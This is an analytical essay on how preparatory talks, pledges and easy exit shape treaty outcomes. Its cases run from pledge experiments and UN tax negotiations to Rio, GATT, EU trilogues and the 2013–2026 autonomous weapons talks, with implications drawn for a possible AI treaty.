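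Groups with a review generally set higher targets and pledged more, but their payments rose much less. The largest increase in payments, 19 per cent, was in the groups that graded at the end, and the statistical evidence for it was weak (P = .112). An increase of that size would still matter, because it cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. With only nine or ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

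When players had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades to those who promised more. Once they could see payments, they graded mainly on those. At the end, players who had made large pledges got worse grades than players who had paid the same amount but pledged less. If governments judge each other this way, a cautious government has a reason to promise little.

In the six least successful groups, an average of 1.66 players per group contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful groups. Barrett and Dannenberg found that conditional cooperators, players willing to cooperate as long as others did so, responded by contributing less themselves. The reactions to an early defection can therefore do more harm than the missing contribution itself.

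Pledges worked better in an earlier game. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave 240 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. Groups that collected €120 kept their remaining money, while those that fell short had a 50 per cent chance of losing it. The computer set the payments for the first three rounds, and in half the groups it made some players richer than others. Half the groups could announce non-binding pledges twice during the game.

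When players had equal wealth, five of ten groups reached the target without pledges and seven of ten with them. With unequal wealth, the number rose from two to six. Players mostly kept their word. After the second round of pledges, the equal groups promised an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30. The unequal groups promised €32.60 and paid €31.80. The increase from five groups to seven could easily be chance, and even the larger increase is based on 20 groups.

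Incentives probably explain much of the difference between the two games. With a fixed target, a player in an equal group ended with €20 if everyone paid €2 a round, but could expect only €17 if everyone stopped after the third round. Someone who expected the others to pay therefore had a selfish reason to pay too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players who kept a promise to contribute red chips gave up money.

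This evidence suggests that states will keep early promises about an AI treaty longer when they mainly need to coordinate, such as on a common format for incident reports, than when each wants the others to accept limits it would rather avoid, such as limits on training runs.

Neither game let players punish a promise-breaker by refusing to deal with them later, which is how a bad reputation would hurt a government. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment that came closer. Students gave substantially more to a climate campaign under a pseudonym that others could recognise in a linked game than they did anonymously.

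### Do voters punish broken commitments?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test Fearon's theory. Respondents in the United States read about a country that invades its neighbour. Depending on the version, the president either stays out or threatens to use force and then does nothing. According to Chaudoin's summary, respondents were about 16 per cent more likely to disapprove when the president had made the empty threat.

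Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the test in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with around 3,000 respondents in each. They found the effect in all seven countries, at about half its original size on average. They had not predicted its size, but its direction now looks well established for democracies.

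Chaudoin points out that the original design does not show why respondents disapprove of the empty threat. They may dislike the inconsistency, dislike threats in general, or think the president should have fought. He tried to separate these reasons in an online survey of about 3,500 Americans, using a scenario closer to treaty-making. In it, the president restricts imports of European metal brackets to protect an American manufacturer. Some respondents read no argument against the decision, while others read that it violated free trade agreements and that Europe would sue. Chaudoin also asked respondents about their views on trade.

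| View on free trade | Approved, having read no counterargument | Approved, having read about the broken agreement | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 68.8% | 58.0% | 10.8 |
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 |

The drop in approval is statistically significant for the whole sample but not for the groups with a view on trade. Chaudoin concludes that most of the effect comes from people without strong opinions. This is plausible, though even their 14-point drop narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. A vague warning of "adverse consequences" also lowered their approval, by 7.6 points. Respondents' views on trade explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the arguments they had read.

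In a follow-up with about 500 people, Chaudoin tested three reasons for objecting to a broken trade agreement: the country was going back on its word, Europe would retaliate, or a court would find the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, but the evidence of an effect was weakest for the broken promise. Critics of a government that leaves preparatory talks would often have only the broken promise to object to, since leaving is usually legal and may provoke no retaliation.

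### From students and respondents to governments

The experiments can show that a mechanism exists. Researchers randomly assigned who could make pledges or who read about a broken agreement, so they can attribute differences in the results to those conditions. Historical cases rarely allow this, partly because leaders who expect serious consequences for backing down avoid making the promise.

These studies are much less useful for estimating the size of the costs to real governments. The students played anonymously for small sums and could see what everyone had paid. A government answers to ministries, companies and a parliament, and can dispute whether it broke a promise. Its leaders may also lose office before the promise falls due. The survey respondents read about the broken commitment a minute before giving their opinion. Real voters may never hear of it, and they vote on other issues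 too. All seven countries in the replication were democracies, so the results may not hold for China.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a state leaves talks before there is a treaty. They involved a military threat, a trade agreement in force or a pledge of money, all of which are firmer commitments than a seat on a preparatory committee. Voters would probably object less to a state leaving such a committee than the survey results suggest.

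### The US departure from the UN tax talks

In 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, asked the UN General Assembly to start discussions on international tax cooperation. Many developing countries wanted rules made in a body where they had an equal say, because the OECD had led most earlier work. A preparatory committee wrote terms of reference for a framework convention and two protocols, one of them on taxing cross-border services in a digital economy. In a November 2024 vote, 125 states supported the terms of reference, nine opposed them and 46 abstained, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

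The new negotiating committee first met on 3 February 2025. That afternoon the American delegation walked out after its delegate said that the convention's goals were inconsistent with US priorities, that the delegation would take no further part and that the United States would oppose the outcome.

When the United States left, it clearly broke with the process, but hardly with an earlier promise. *Un accordo sulle tasse può cambiare il mondo* (2026), an opinion article by the economist Thomas Piketty in Internazionale, notes that the United States was one of the nine states that had voted against the terms of reference. The administration that left had been in office for two weeks. Other governments learned little about whether it would keep its word, so the case is a better test of lost influence than of reputation, which it tests poorly.

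The remaining states spent much of that week arguing about how to make decisions. France and several others proposed that the committee decide only by consensus. They lost by 98 votes to 42, with ten abstentions, so one more vote would not have changed the result. The committee agreed that once efforts to reach consensus were exhausted, a two-thirds majority could decide substantive matters in a protocol. The convention itself needs only a simple majority, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*.

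In the 2009 arms trade talks, the United States obtained a consensus rule by making its participation conditional on one. In 2025 it left before the committee had settled its decision-making rule, so it could no longer offer its participation in exchange for consensus. It might have failed even if it had stayed, since developing countries were determined to prevent a veto.

No other state followed. Japan dissociated itself from the voting decision and said it would reassess its participation, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025) records that it was still arguing for changes to the draft that month. The chair said at the time that the talks were on schedule. A sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and the General Assembly is due to vote on the convention in September 2027, according to taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*.

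The US departure has had less visible effect on the text. In *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, published in February 2026, the campaign network Eurodad hoped for a more ambitious treaty without the United States, but complained that European governments were trying to strip the draft of content. By then negotiators had softened wording that linked fossil fuel profits to compensation for climate damage and had removed a planned global register of assets, according to National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework*. Leaving may have made little difference to the United States on these points, because others with similar interests stayed to argue for them.

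The larger losses may come later. Pinner (2026) reports in *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* that some states support a duty to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match the convention. This duty would not bind the United States, but its treaty partners could make new demands based on wording it did not help draft. American companies would also have to pay any taxes that other countries introduced on business done there. But the United States may lose very little if many other large economies also stay out.

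### From Bletchley to Paris

A state can face even fewer consequences for abandoning an early commitment that was vague. In November 2023, at a summit hosted by the United Kingdom, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to work together on the risks. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all joined, but none of them promised to negotiate a treaty or support later declarations.

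At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

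The American refusal fitted a wider change of policy under a new president. Britain also had a new government, but it said it objected partly because the Paris text neglected security, which was closer to what the Bletchley summit had focused on. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The Bletchley Declaration required so little that both countries could plausibly say they had kept to it.

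In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that the government was risking its credibility on safe AI, while the trade association UKAI welcomed the decision. This resembles Chaudoin's finding that people who care about a policy judge a government mainly on the policy. Neither country lost its place in the summit series, and the next host, India, had signed the statement they rejected.

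### Does cheap exit make preparation empty?

If a government can leave negotiations with few consequences, the others learn little from its participation about what it will eventually accept. They may spend years adjusting a text to suit a state that never joins. On this view, the Bletchley Declaration attracted many signatures because it committed nobody to anything difficult, and the Paris summit showed how little agreement there had been.

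A government that expects backing out to harm it may not join the talks at all. Powerful states have the most alternatives to a treaty, so they may be the first to stay away. Zartman's account of prenegotiation suggests that early talks let such states learn what others want before committing themselves. The United States and China seem unlikely to sign a demanding text on frontier AI at the first summit on the subject.

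We cannot tell from these cases how much easy exit increases attendance, because nobody can observe which governments would have stayed away if leaving had been harder. The tax talks show that easy exit does not guarantee attendance, since the United States left even though it had promised almost nothing. Both views can be right about the same talks, because easy exit may bring in more states while making their participation less informative.

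Much then depends on what other states will do to keep a reluctant state involved. In the Council of Europe's AI negotiations, governments that wanted an American signature accepted weaker rules for private companies, and the United States has still not ratified the treaty. In the tax talks, states refused to give opponents a veto and continued without the United States.

Governments can increase the influence a state loses by leaving a negotiation more easily than they can make its voters care about a preparatory committee. A voting rule and a deadline make it more likely that the text will proceed without that state. This works only if the treaty is still worth having. Other countries can tax American companies on their own territory even if the United States stays out of a tax treaty, but a treaty on reporting AI training runs would miss many of the most important runs if the countries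 where they take place stayed out.

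## How preparation becomes the negotiation without a decision

Absorption occurs when preparatory talks settle most of a treaty's substance before the main negotiation opens. Prolongation occurs when states keep renewing the preparatory talks, so that the main negotiation never opens. After ten years of this, there may be nobody who still expects a treaty. Either counts as drift if no one decided that it should happen.

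Suppose states set up a working group to study options for the training-run reporting treaty. It would be a case of absorption if the group gave the later conference a nearly complete text, and of prolongation if states instead gave the group its eighth one-year extension.

### Why no one has to decide

Delegates tend to start bargaining as soon as they see a possible trade. If one would accept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports in return for a university exemption, and another would accept the exemption in return for the deadline, neither gains much by waiting two years for a conference. Once they have made the trade, neither has much reason to reopen it, so the wording tends to stay in the draft.

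Governments also often send the same people to both stages. These delegates know why each sentence is worded the way it is, and a minister who arrives for the last week usually does not. If the minister dislikes a sentence, the person to ask is the official who negotiated it.

A fixed conference date also shifts work into the preparatory stage. Delegates cannot settle hundreds of points in two weeks with heads of government waiting, so the preparatory committee tries to leave as few open as possible.

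Preparatory talks drag on for a different reason. When the working group's mandate runs out, supporters of a treaty most want to open negotiations and least want to stop. Opponents want the reverse, so both sides rank another year of study second. Under consensus, opponents can block negotiations. They could also block the renewal and let the group lapse, but then others would blame them for ending the talks, and another year of study does them little harm. It may even help them, since they can point to the group whenever someone proposes a treaty elsewhere. So the group gets another year, and then another, unless somebody's preferences change. States have repeatedly extended the autonomous weapons talks in this way.

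### An illustration in numbers

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose each round of preparatory talks settles a fifth of the points still open, and nobody reopens a settled one. The share of points still open after *n* rounds is then 0.8 to the power of *n*. In the last column, each round also reopens a tenth of the points settled earlier.

| Rounds completed | Points still open, with no reopening | Points still open, with some reopening |
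|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |

If settled points are never reopened, a conference that starts after ten rounds has about a ninth of the points still open, even though no single round decided the outcome or settled a majority of the points then open. If some settled points are reopened, the open share never falls below a third. Much of this narrowing therefore comes from the habit of leaving settled points alone rather than from the pace of the talks.

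In real talks, however, delegates usually settle the easy points first, so the last 11 per cent may include the questions that matter most, such as who pays.

### Agenda 21 before the Rio summit

A real figure comes from the 1992 Earth Summit, the UN conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Its longest product was Agenda 21, a 40-chapter action plan with no legal force. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992), the preparatory committee had negotiated 85 per cent of Agenda 21 and cleared that portion of brackets by the end of its last session, in New York that April. The bulletin gives no unit for the figure, such as paragraphs, pages or words, so it is best read as an estimate by people who had followed the talks closely. Governments had started negotiating the text only at the third of the committee's four sessions, so they worked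 much faster than in the illustration.

Everything was still formally open when the committee sent the draft chapters to Rio "for further consideration", the wording in its decisions as reprinted by the United Nations. But the conference never discussed several finished chapters, including those on science, education and population.

Many of the people who prepared for the Rio summit also negotiated there. Tommy Koh of Singapore had chaired the preparatory committee, and Raghavan (1992) reports in *Earth Summit* that officials elected him to chair the Main Committee, which did the negotiating in Rio. Earth Negotiations Bulletin described that committee as essentially a fifth preparatory session. When ministers joined, they could make decisions that officials could not, but they often did not know the history of an issue and slowed the negotiations.

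The United States asked to reopen an agreed, unbracketed paragraph that made development depend on a favourable world economy, because it wanted more emphasis on developing countries' own policies. The paragraph stayed as it was, since the United States "had no ground to reopen it". Cordova (1992) reported in *Agenda 21 has Hard Road Ahead* that the G-77, the developing countries' group, and the European Community criticised American attempts to reopen approved points.

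The United States, with some others, succeeded in another objection, to the phrase "people under occupation" in several unbracketed passages. Koh brokered a compromise that removed the phrase from Agenda 21 but kept it in the Rio Declaration, a separate list of 27 principles. A government with allies and a strong objection could therefore reopen agreed text, although it was hard to do.

The Declaration reached Rio without brackets, partly because of how Koh handled the last night in New York. Israel had threatened to prevent unanimous approval because the text referred to occupation. *Summary report, 2 March* (Bernstein, Chasek and Goree, 1992) credits Koh's insistence on a clean text, the late hour and "a very fast gavel" with cutting the debate short. In Rio, every country agreed not to reopen the substance except the United States, which put its reservations in writing.

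The conference was less of a formality than the 85 per cent figure suggests. The remaining text covered finance, technology transfer, forests and the atmosphere, and more than a hundred paragraphs on finance were spread across the chapters. The Main Committee ran out of time at 6 a.m. on 11 June with three of these subjects unresolved, and ministers had to settle them.

Governments had deliberately kept some of the subjects open. On the last day in New York, Yemen, speaking for the Arab Group, asked for brackets around the whole chapter on the atmosphere, which the group thought put too much emphasis on energy efficiency. Malaysia tried to do the same to the chapter on forests because it opposed any mention of a future forest treaty. Ministers then settled for language about considering "all kinds of appropriate internationally agreed arrangements". A state that sees preparation becoming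 the negotiation can stop this on the points it cares about most, if it is willing to hold up everyone else.

### Officials and informal talks in the European Union

The EU makes hundreds of laws in each five-year parliamentary term, so researchers can count what preparation settles, which they can only estimate for a single conference. Laws need approval from the Council, where ministers from the member governments meet. A proposal first goes to a working party of national officials. If they disagree, it moves up to a committee of senior officials, and only then to ministers. If officials agree, whichever ministers are meeting adopt the text in a batch without discussion, so agriculture ministers can pass an asylum law.

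Textbooks long repeated that officials settled 85 to 90 per cent of Council decisions. Häge (2008), in *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?*, notes that the book behind this figure called it hearsay, and that it apparently came from one member of the senior committee. He used Council records to follow 180 binding acts of 2003 from proposal to adoption:

| Where the Council settled the text | Acts | Share |
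|---|---|---|
| Working party | 77 | 43% |
| Senior committee | 40 | 22% |
| Ministers | 63 | 35% |

Ministers had also discussed 24 of the acts that officials finished. They never discussed the other 93, which were just over half of all the acts. Ministers themselves settled none of the seven acts on external relations, 27 per cent of those on agriculture, 67 per cent of those on transport and five of the six on employment. Häge (2007) had found that officials mostly decide proposals that are complex and attract little political attention. This resembles Rio, where the technical chapters passed unchanged and ministers argued about money.

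A second shift has taken place between the Council and the European Parliament, which now agree most files at first reading. The two must agree on an identical text and have up to three readings, but they can agree earlier in informal meetings with the European Commission, known as trilogues. The Council of the EU's *Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2023) counts 22 files concluded in the second half of 1999, nine of them at first reading. *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), from the Parliament's research service (EPRS), puts the share agreed at first reading at 89 per cent for the 2014 to 2019 term and 86 per cent for 2019 to 2024. In the later term, the two agreed the remaining 14 per cent early in the second reading, so no file went to a third.

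Some first-reading agreements are reached without informal talks. In the 2019 to 2024 term, 118 of 415 files needed no trilogue, partly because Parliament used its urgent procedure more often. Trilogues, which take place outside the formal readings, were therefore used for at most 72 per cent of files, which is still a large share.

Parliament can vote down an early agreement, but then the negotiators lose face and both institutions have to start bargaining again. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2016), in *The impact of informalisation*, therefore expected party groups to enforce more discipline on early agreements. In votes from 1999 to 2011, they found that members did vote more uniformly on these agreements, but only in the centrist parties. The other parties had perhaps put less into them.

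A formal stage can go unused for years and still matter when one side has a reason to hold out, as the third reading did in 2026. A proposal on air passengers' rights had been stuck in the Council for over a decade. In March 2026, Table.Media's *Passenger rights* (2026) reported that it might go to a conciliation committee, the procedure's last stage, which would be the first in 13 years. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 16 June (EPRS, 2026). Parliament approved the deal in July, and *Plenary round-up* (Ferguson, Sochacka and Scipioni, 2026) notes that its negotiators had kept compensation for delays of three hours or more.

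Treaty preparation resembles this only in part. Del Monte (2025) explains in *Understanding trilogue* that the EU's treaties put Parliament and the Council on an equal footing as lawmakers. An early deal therefore shortens a procedure that both have already accepted, and the people who negotiate it have authority to do so. The resulting law also binds member states without separate ratification, whereas a state can decline to join a treaty it dislikes. And because the same institutions deal with each other on hundreds of files, a negotiator who breaks a bargain soon faces consequences. These differences should make early settlement easier in the EU than in a one-off treaty negotiation.

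The difference in oversight has the opposite effect. The European Parliament's rules now set out how to conduct trilogues and keep the responsible committee and the full Parliament informed (EPRS, 2025). Few treaty preparatory bodies have comparable rules, so a national parliament may learn of a bargain only once it is finished. The EU figures cannot show which of these differences matters more.

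### How a provisional tariff agreement replaced a trade organization

At Rio the conference at least adopted what the preparatory committee had drafted, whereas in the 1940s a preparatory committee produced an agreement that replaced the treaty the committee was preparing.

After the Second World War, the United States and Britain wanted an International Trade Organization (ITO) alongside the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. In February 1946 the UN's Economic and Social Council called a world conference on trade and employment and set up a preparatory committee of 19 countries to draw up an agenda and a draft convention. All except the Soviet Union met in London that autumn. Wilson (1947) writes in *Toward a World Conference on Trade and Employment* that the meeting did not formally commit the governments, but he cites a *New York Times* estimate that by the end they had agreed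 on 90 per cent of the text of the ITO's charter.

In November 1946, the committee also agreed that the main trading countries would negotiate tariff cuts among themselves straight away. *70th Anniversary of the GATT* (Santana, 2017) explains that the United States proposed this because it feared the charter would take too long to finish. The resulting General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) would be legally separate from the ITO but temporary, since the ITO would take over the tariff cuts once it existed.

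Tariff cuts alone would have been easy to evade, since a country could lower a tariff and then ban the import. The negotiators therefore copied the rules they needed from the draft charter. In July 1947 a working party of five countries advised the committee not to discuss the details of the copied articles, because other delegates were already negotiating them for the charter. Its report, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Tariff Negotiations Working Party*, also recommended keeping joint action under GATT as informal as possible, with "no suggestion" that governments were setting up a provisional trade organization.

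The talks in Geneva nearly failed that summer. Will Clayton, the senior American trade official, wanted Britain to abolish preferences, the lower tariffs that it and other Commonwealth countries charged each other. When Britain refused, he proposed dropping Britain and making a deal with the other countries. Santana, drawing on the historian Thomas Zeiler, writes that Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, persuaded President Truman that a thin agreement was better than none. By then, leaving would have done political damage that had little to do with tariffs, because a public break with Britain would have hurt American plans for Europe just as the Cold War was beginning. Britain kept its preferences but could not increase them.

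Negotiators also wanted quick results, but most governments told the UN secretariat that they would need their parliaments' approval. To avoid waiting for it, the negotiators used a separate protocol that applied GATT provisionally. On 30 October 1947, 23 governments signed a Final Act that fixed the wording of GATT. Six of them also signed the protocol that day, and Australia and France had until mid-November to follow. From 1 January 1948, the protocol's signatories would apply the tariff cuts, and would apply the copied rules as far as their existing laws allowed.

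Formally, the upcoming world conference could still start again. The United Nations' *Final Act Adopted at the Conclusion of the Second Session* (1947) states that signing it did not "in any way prejudice" a government's freedom of action at the conference. The conference met in Havana and finished the ITO charter in March 1948.

The charter then failed in Washington. Santana writes that Congress refused to ratify it in 1950. But according to an EBSCO reference article, it never reached the Senate because its supporters expected to lose, and GATT became the basis of an international institution "by default". The Levy Institute, an American economics research centre, blames the failure on political divisions over the charter's compromises. GATT itself never formally entered into force. Governments applied it provisionally for almost 50 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced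 it in 1995. The protocol ended a year later.

Governments took many of these steps openly:

| Step | Did governments decide it? |
|---|---|
| Negotiating tariffs before the charter was ready | Yes, by a committee resolution in November 1946 |
| Copying trade rules from the draft charter | Yes, though the working party advised against discussing them in detail again |
| Keeping GATT separate from the Economic and Social Council's approval process | Yes, in August 1947 |
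| Applying GATT provisionally | Yes, each government that signed the protocol |
| Making GATT the main framework for world trade | No; the working party had tried to avoid even the appearance of it |
| Applying it provisionally for almost 50 years | Not in 1947; it followed from the charter's failure, and each government could have withdrawn |

The case is strong evidence that a preparatory body's work can outlast its purpose, but weaker evidence that preparation drifts into negotiation without a decision. The tariff negotiators had a mandate from November 1946, so their work on GATT was no longer preparatory. They were still preparing the ITO, and nobody had chosen what happened to it. The working party foresaw part of the problem and proposed that governments meet to consider how to supplement GATT if the ITO charter was not in force by November 1948. That proposal allowed for the charter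 being delayed, but not for it failing.

### Is it really drift?

Much of what looks like drift may be deliberate. In the UN's review of treaty-making, most governments that addressed the point wanted preparatory bodies to deliver nearly finished drafts. The United States chose to separate the tariff talks from the charter, and the Arab Group understood the effect of asking for brackets around a chapter. A government that opposes a treaty but does not want to say so has good reason to support another year of study. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a group is stuck by accident or because someone is holding it back.

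Whether a delay is deliberate also depends on the state. Under consensus, one government can delay a treaty intentionally while forty others agree to each extension without ever choosing the result. Because only one member acted strategically, it would be wrong to describe the whole process as a choice rather than drift.

Researchers could use several signs to tell the two apart:

| What to examine | Points to a deliberate choice | Points to drift |
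|---|---|---|
| Who objects when someone proposes a formal upgrade to negotiations | The same few states each time, for reasons that fit their interests | Nobody in particular; the meeting runs out of time or puts the item off |
| How delegates answer a request to reopen a point | They defend the substance | They reply that the text is already agreed |
| What governments wrote beforehand | Instructions or plans that describe the eventual result | Plans for a different result |
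| What happens when an objector's stated condition is met | The state finds a new condition | The state drops its objection |

The American attempt to reopen the development paragraph looks like drift by the second sign, because the recorded reason for keeping the paragraph was that it had no brackets. Other governments may still have supported the wording. The G-77 probably wanted it, and an appeal to procedure was the quickest way to keep it.

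The 1946 and 1947 plans for GATT describe a temporary agreement inside a larger organization, so its long life was unintended by the third sign. The answer is more complicated by the first sign. The ITO charter was the formal upgrade, and the decisive resistance to it came from the US Congress, which had no seat on the preparatory committee. Opponents in Congress deliberately rejected the ITO, but that did not mean they wanted GATT to take its place.

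The Council's working parties show little drift by any of these tests. Member governments know that officials will settle the uncontroversial files, and officials pass any file they cannot agree on to a higher level.

The first sign is the easiest to observe, but it can mislead. Supporters may never propose an upgrade because they expect it to fail, which leaves no objection on record. A state may also stay silent because another state is already objecting. One remedy is to check how the same states vote on the same question in a body that does not require consensus, such as the UN General Assembly. A government that accepts every extension in the consensus body but votes against negotiations in the Assembly is probably choosing delay. If nearly all the states vote for negotiations in the Assembly but the talks still make no progress, the few that vote against or abstain are the first place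 to look for an explanation.

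## Autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to identify and attack targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts or prohibits weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. New rules would usually take the form of a protocol, an additional treaty that each party can join or refuse. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto, even over a meeting's agenda.

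After more than twelve years of talks, the parties have agreed on the outline of an instrument but never on a mandate to "negotiate" one. The talks have been prolonged, though the texts have advanced.

### Five mandates

| Date | What the experts had to do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area | Informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 |
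| December 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations" | A formal expert group from 2017, and 11 guiding principles in 2019 |
| December 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | Ten days of talks in 2022 |
| November 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Agreed elements in September 2026 |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | A text and a recommendation on its legal form, due in 2028 |

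In 2013, the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and they held three such meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At their 2016 review conference, a larger meeting held every five years, they created a group of governmental experts open to all parties.

In 2019 the group completed its guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and contain no prohibitions, but India was still citing them in 2026 as the basis for the group's later work.

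Supporters of a treaty tried to upgrade the mandate at the December 2021 review conference, but Russia, the United States and others opposed them, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The parties settled on the wording about "possible measures", which United Nations (2022) documents reproduce. Germany's disarmament ambassador read this wording as a mandate to agree on concrete measures the following year, but experts cited in Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* saw no mandate for substantive work on a binding measure. By November 2022, Human Rights Watch (2022) had concluded that the forum could not make meaningful progress and was arguing for leaving it.

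The 2023 mandate, reprinted in full in a United Nations (2025) document, was more specific. It called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft the content of rules without deciding whether they would be legally binding. In remarks the Government of the Netherlands published as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, noted that the group had never had a three-year mandate before.

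That month, 164 states had backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argued that the three-year mandate was meant to keep the Assembly from doing effective work on the subject. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of groups that want a treaty, and it was inferring a motive. But the mandate did give any government that preferred the Geneva talks a reason to tell the Assembly to wait.

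### The September elements

In den Bosch put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 that combined states' proposals, and the group revised it for two and a half years. Chair's texts like this one usually become harder to change as talks go on. By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on parts of it, including a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as weapons and other technology that work together and can find, choose and attack a target with no human involvement in those steps. The text opens with a variant of the negotiators' usual safeguard, that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

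Some delegations used that safeguard in the final week. The group adopted its report during the night of 4 September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists what disappeared:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- references to international law other than international humanitarian law
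- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The last of these cuts, which removed a requirement that the systems be predictable and explainable, also affected provisions that stayed in. A few weeks earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had explained that this requirement worked together with the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit (ICRC, 2026). Without the requirement, a government has more room to decide for itself whether it can anticipate a weapon's effects well enough. A weaker provision survived, requiring that people be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect.

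In the Council of Europe's AI negotiations, early wording tended to last where its opponents did not object strongly. The opponents in Geneva did, and each had a veto, so two and a half years of work on a paragraph did little to protect it. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the Geneva talks.

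The remaining text was still the most detailed the group had ever agreed. In den Bosch presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, records his summary. The elements describe the weapons, prohibit some and regulate others, and require human judgement and control so that users comply with the law. They also cover accountability and ways to reduce risk during a system's life cycle.

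### What governments wanted from the review conference

Delegates at the preparatory committee praised the report but disagreed about what should follow it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama later proposed opening negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations after the September session, 70 of them parties to the convention.

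| Participant | Preferred next step |
|---|---|
| The seven proposing states | Negotiations on rules to keep weapons under human control |
| Russia | A new mandate for the expert group as a forum for discussion, with no new prohibitions |
| United States | Several more years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions |
| India | Time for further deliberation, and exchanges about national practice |
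| China | A mandate that all parties accept, to continue developing rules |
| France | Negotiations if possible, leading to a mix of binding and non-binding provisions |
| Red Cross | Immediate negotiations on a binding instrument |
| Campaign groups | One year to negotiate a protocol |

Russia's delegate said openly that there was no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons had large advantages, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

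The American position was less clear. The US delegate welcomed the paragraphs on human judgement and the description of the weapons, which the delegate said had long eluded the group, but named other questions that needed more time, such as when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Washington proposed five years for any negotiations. A government might ask for that because it has sincere technical concerns or because it wants to delay. Delay will look like the more likely motive if the group resolves the questions the delegate named and Washington then raises new ones.

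Panama, unusually, wanted to cut the group's meetings to at most five days a year if the parties would not agree to negotiate, because it doubted the value of repeating the same discussions. Most treaty supporters would still rather have another round of study than let the talks lapse, but Panama was close to giving up that preference.

### How consensus worked in practice

The veto affected the talks long before anyone reached the wording of a mandate. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Its president had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be that short, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

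On 16 November 2026, the first day of the review conference, Russia objected to the participation of observers including the European Union and civil society groups, and the parties again had to talk informally. On Thursday the Russian delegation repeatedly asked for changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, later regretted that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were applying the convention, one of its purposes.

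The conference was due to end on Friday, but delegates argued over a few words through the night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, also said that some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

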